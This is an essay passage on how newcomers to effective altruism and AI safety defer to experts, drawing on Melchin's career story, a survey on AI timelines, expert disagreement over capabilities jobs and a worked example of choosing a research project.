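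Melchin came across effective altruism in 2012, shortly before starting a mathematics degree. She gave up her political work because the community didn't seem to value it, and stopped trying for good grades because they seemed unnecessary for a job at an EA organisation. In 2018 she applied for about seven jobs, all at EA organisations, and reached the last stage four times but got none of them. She came closest at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, which gave her a three-month trial but then couldn't provide a visa. In January 2020 she became a data analyst in the British civil service, where she was much happier and soon got a promotion.

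For several years, the main message she took from the community was to defer rather than trust her own judgement, though nobody told her whom to defer to. Some of what she deferred to was garbled. People kept repeating that EA organisations were short of talent, so she assumed one would hire her, but 80,000 Hours' own articles advised readers to keep their options open and have a fallback plan.

In a comment under her post, Melchin said she wasn't sure that her mistake had been deferring too much, so her story may support the speakers who complained about deference less than it seems to. She had put a vague question, "what should I be doing?", to a vague panel of experts, "the community". She thought she should have broken the question up and decided whom to ask about each part. 80,000 Hours could have told her which roles in a field looked promising, and she could have checked its answer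 with a couple of people in that field, but nobody could have told her which jobs she would be good at.

Another commenter gave an example that shows why breaking up a question helps. Suppose an organisation deserves a grant only if AI risk is high and the organisation is the best one working on it. Everyone starts at 50% on each point. Alice and Bob then see evidence that raises the first to 90%, while Carol sees evidence that raises the second to 90%. All three now say the organisation has a 45% chance of deserving the grant. Someone who combines Alice's evidence with Carol's should say 81%, but combining Alice's with Bob's can't justify more than 50%, because neither of them has evidence about the organisation. A listener who hears only "45%" from each person can't tell whose evidence is about AI risk and whose is about the organisation.

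Melchin's story can't show how common her experience was or whether the advice did harm on average. Her husband thought she had lost about two years to the focus on EA jobs, but another commenter replied that most graduates get no guidance at all, and that flawed advice may still be better than none.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) came closer to measuring deference. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, answered a survey asking whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were their own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the subject for Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Giving first choices more weight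 than second or third choices hardly changed the results.

Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky were three of the five most popular authorities. A chart in *Deference on AI timelines* puts them in a single cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, so they were partly repeating each other.

The survey's 91 respondents volunteered, so its percentages are less reliable than those from a random sample of the same size, which would have a margin of error of up to about ten points. The survey shows that some forum users relied on the same handful of people, as the anonymous speakers had said, but not what share of newcomers did. It also can't show that anyone deferred too much, because someone who named Cotra may have read her whole report and checked the parts they understood.

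The answers of people who named themselves are also hard to interpret. One commenter suspected that some of them answered this way because it is cool to have your own view. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum discussion from the month of the survey, another participant argued that people often give technical reasons for views they hold out of deference. Someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away "because of" some technical fact may think the fact persuaded them, when they actually trusted the speaker. Clarke admitted to doing this "loads". One way to check is to ask whether the same argument would have convinced you coming from a stranger.

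People with unusual views may also feel pressure to hide them. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, someone who had taken a survey of researchers in August 2020 recalled feeling odd about answering 65% to questions where they expected respected members of the community to say 10%. They also worried about making the community look weird. They gave their real answer anyway, believing the survey was anonymous, but they might not have done so in a meeting.

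### How the consensus has fared since 2020

The community's most important claim about AI in 2019 and 2020, that it would matter enormously and that too few people were preparing for it, has held up very well. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, told its podcast host, Qureshi, that AI was already very good at software tasks that take several hours. Some of the forecasters with the best records had told him there was a 10% chance that AI research would be automated that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a leading AI company, put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

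The community did worse at predicting dates. In 2020, Cotra circulated a draft report that compared the computation needed to train an AI system with estimates for the human brain. Her central estimate for AI that would transform the world was around 2050. As late as 2022, Nanda's *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* cited this method as giving "30-ish year" timelines for human-level AI. Cotra moved her own estimate to about 2040 that year. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with risks from AI gave the year by which they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was as likely as not to have arrived. Their median answer was 2033.

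These estimates come from different people and use different definitions, and none of the dates has arrived. But if the recent ones are closer to the truth, a newcomer who adopted the best-known estimate from 2020 was wrong by more than a decade. Around the time of Clarke's survey, Kokotajlo's estimate was five to seven years, which now looks much better. Newcomers had little basis for choosing between him and Cotra, since neither had a long public record on such questions.

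The anonymous speaker who thought people trusted timelines too much was therefore probably right about how weak the evidence was. But a poorly checked estimate can be wrong in either direction, and these timelines seem to have been too long. The speaker's suggestion to build general skills and keep many options open now looks worse than it did in 2020, because it could delay entry into the field by several years. The delay may still have been worthwhile for someone whose general skills included machine learning or experience in government.

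Trust in people failed more dramatically in the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, the community's best-known example of earning to give. His FTX Future Fund paid for work on AI safety, among other things. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and some people never received the grants it had promised them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. People who were right that AI safety needed money had no special ability to judge whether this money was sound, and very few of those who vouched for him can have seen FTX's accounts. A newcomer considering a job that depends on one donor can at least ask how many months of salaries the organisation has in the bank.

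People can also choose a good topic but follow a poor plan. Many newcomers entered mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what AI models do by studying their internal workings, hoping to fully reverse-engineer a model. By July 2025 Nanda was running Google DeepMind's team in this field. He told 80,000 Hours' Rob Wiblin that he had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He had also stopped recommending one of his earlier lines of research, which studied small models that learn artificial mathematical tasks. Anyone who copied his plan in 2022 and never checked whether he had changed his mind would have been deferring to a view he no longer held, although much of what they learned would have carried over to newer projects.

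### What to work out alone

When Nanda entered the field, people told him to form his own view of AI safety, and trying to do so almost made him give up. He thought he had to work out, before graduating, whether the problem was real and which line of research was best. He eventually took a year out to do three internships on different kinds of research. He then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability, though he wasn't sure it was the best option.

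In his 2022 essay, Nanda considered four reasons to form one's own views. He was "pretty unconvinced" that this leads to truer beliefs, because it isn't hard to find several smarter people who have thought about a question for longer and average their beliefs. He thought helping the community notice its errors deserved at most 5% of his effort. He cared most about motivation, because he found it hard to work on something he didn't believe in. The quality of his research came second, because a researcher makes many small decisions every day and makes them badly without a clear idea of what the work is for.

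Nanda illustrated this with ten good researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer who can't tell which one is right should give each a 10% chance. He thought the newcomer would still do better to pick one at random, adopt that person's views completely and get to work.

This only follows if progress on an agenda grows more than proportionally with the time spent on it. If a tenth of a person's time produced a tenth of the progress, spreading the time over all ten agendas would have the same expected value as picking one. But suppose a year of full-time work on an agenda produces 100 units of progress and a tenth of a year produces only 1, because learning the methods takes months. Picking one agenda at random then gives a 10% chance of 100 useful units, or 10 on average, while spreading the time guarantees 1.

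Nanda made big decisions by deferring a lot, and developed his own views gradually by doing research. He compared this to a PhD, which takes years to give someone an independent view of one narrow subject. He also suggested asking how much feedback an expert gets from the world. He was much more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. By the same standard, a mentor's opinion on how to run an experiment deserves more trust than their opinion on which research agenda will matter in ten years.

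80,000 Hours gave similar advice in *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make* (2023). Lawsen, then one of its careers advisers, described readers who saw technical AI safety research at the top of its list and concluded that they had to do it, however badly it suited them. He also met people who suppressed their own intuitions because they assumed some "super-smart people" must have worked everything out. But he thought that refusing to listen to anyone might be an even bigger mistake.

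In the full 80,000 Hours interview, he compared a supervisor whose students do extremely well year after year with one who shares a student's exact interest, such as clean air for preventing pandemics. He thought people should choose the better teacher more often than they do. He also recommended choosing a plan and sticking to it for a fixed period before looking at alternatives, because a person who keeps wondering about other options never finds out how good the current one is. In a comment, he added that these mistakes were much more common among people who read a lot of EA content than among typical readers of the website.

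Todd's 2026 book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, came out when the organisation was taking very short timelines seriously. Discussing it with Qureshi, he described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and explained why not everyone needs to bet on the shortest. A senior government official can do a great deal in the next two years, while a new graduate may have more influence after learning for a while, so they can make different plans even if they accept the same forecast. Todd also said that organisations were short of people for operations, communications and policy, so even someone who accepts his whole view of AI needn't become a technical researcher.

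Newcomers can now also defer to an AI careers adviser, which 80,000 Hours offers and which is built on Anthropic's model Claude. In 80,000 Hours' *AI uplift for careers*, a staff member praises the adviser but warns that some of its answers have been poorly calibrated. If thousands of people ask the same system for career advice, any mistake it makes will turn up in many of their plans.

### A question without a consensus

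On some questions there is no majority to follow. In a later anonymous collection, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that makes AI systems more capable. Eleven replied in writing, and 80,000 Hours published their answers in full, labelled "Expert 1" to "Expert 11". Unlike in the original series, readers can tell the speakers apart and know how many people the organisation asked, though they still can't know what the other eleven thought.

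Expert 5 said there was no plan for stopping AGI from destroying the world, and told readers not to take work that would involve publishing advances or drawing more people into the field. Expert 9 thought it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up progress in the hope that more advanced models would help safety research. Expert 10 thought the EA community worried too much about this, because a single engineer has little effect on the pace of progress and can easily outweigh that effect by doing good in other ways.

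The experts disagreed partly about how much one more researcher speeds up AI progress. Expert 8 noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021, so one more person increases the total by 1/6,000. Expert 9 thought the best researchers were responsible for a large share of progress, in which case the average is a poor estimate of their individual effect. Expert 8 may be right about typical researchers and Expert 9 about the best ones. The experts would still disagree about how much harm a given amount of acceleration does. Expert 8 thought it reduced safety only a little at that stage. Expert 3 imagined a safety problem that takes twenty years to solve before AGI exists, or ten years once researchers have an AGI to study. If humanity survives for only five years after building AGI, work on that problem has to start well beforehand, and every year of acceleration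 leaves less time for it.

Newcomers have to either accept a job or turn it down, so averaging these opinions wouldn't help them choose. They can still use the precautions that some of the experts recommended, which take little effort and are useful whichever expert is right about the main question. Experts 1 and 4 both warned that people who work on capabilities tend to drift towards thinking that AI risk is small or easy to deal with. Expert 4 recommended keeping friends who worry about the risk, and Expert 10 recommended avoiding any financial situation that would make it hard to leave the job. Expert 6 told students not to worry, because most student projects don't matter much either way, and to choose the project that would teach them most.

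The wider field is divided as well. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, many of whom thought the main threat was a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. But the interviewer heard more opposition to the standard views than expected, and thought the field was more split than outsiders might infer. A newcomer who hears that "the field thinks" something should ask which people think it.

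### A mentor's agenda or one's own idea

Suppose Ruth has a degree in computer science and a place on a twelve-week research fellowship. Her mentor is trying to build a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. Ruth suspects that models contradict themselves more when they lie, so she would rather ask each question in ten wordings and count the contradictions.

A newcomer with her own research idea should expect it to fail. According to *How to succeed as an early stage researcher*, whose author knows AI governance best, 80–100% of the project ideas people have early in a research career are bad. Nanda's 2025 guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, advises beginners not to worry if they can't yet choose good problems, and to get one from a mentor or extend a published paper. Nanda also told a newcomer agonising over which agenda to choose that they would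 learn more from trying out the basics, for instance in a small weekend project, than from reading and thinking.

Ruth can rely on her mentor's judgement about what other people have already tried, which comparisons a convincing paper needs and how much work fits into twelve weeks, because he has had plenty of feedback on all three. She can also take it on trust for now that detecting lies is worth twelve weeks of her time, but she should ask him how his work would reduce the risk from AI and what would make him abandon it. Using Nanda's technique, she can repeat his answer in her own words until he agrees she has understood it. She can then write down which steps she is still taking on trust and ask a researcher with a different agenda what is wrong with them.

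Her own idea is quick to test, so she spends the first week on it. Her mentor points out that models also contradict themselves when they don't know the answer, so she picks 200 questions that a freely available model reliably gets right and tells it to lie on a random 100 of them. Guessing would classify about 50% of the answers correctly, give or take 3.5 percentage points. Before looking at the results, she writes down that she will continue only if counting contradictions classifies at least 65% correctly and works better than asking the model whether it lied.

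Suppose one in five ideas like hers is good, and that 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones would pass her test. Out of 100 ideas, 18 good ones and 16 bad ones would pass, so a pass raises the chance that hers is good from 20% to about 53%. That justifies asking her mentor to supervise two more weeks on it, but not turning down the fellowship. If the idea fails the test, the chance drops to about 3%, and she joins his project having lost a week.

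Someone starting a twelve-week AI safety fellowship should also check the mentor, by asking his former students how often he met them and what they went on to do. Only she can judge whether she enjoys the work. Once she has chosen a project, she should stick with it until the fellowship ends and ignore other research agendas she hears about. She should still apply for a few ordinary machine learning jobs before then, in case her mentor's next grant doesn't come through.
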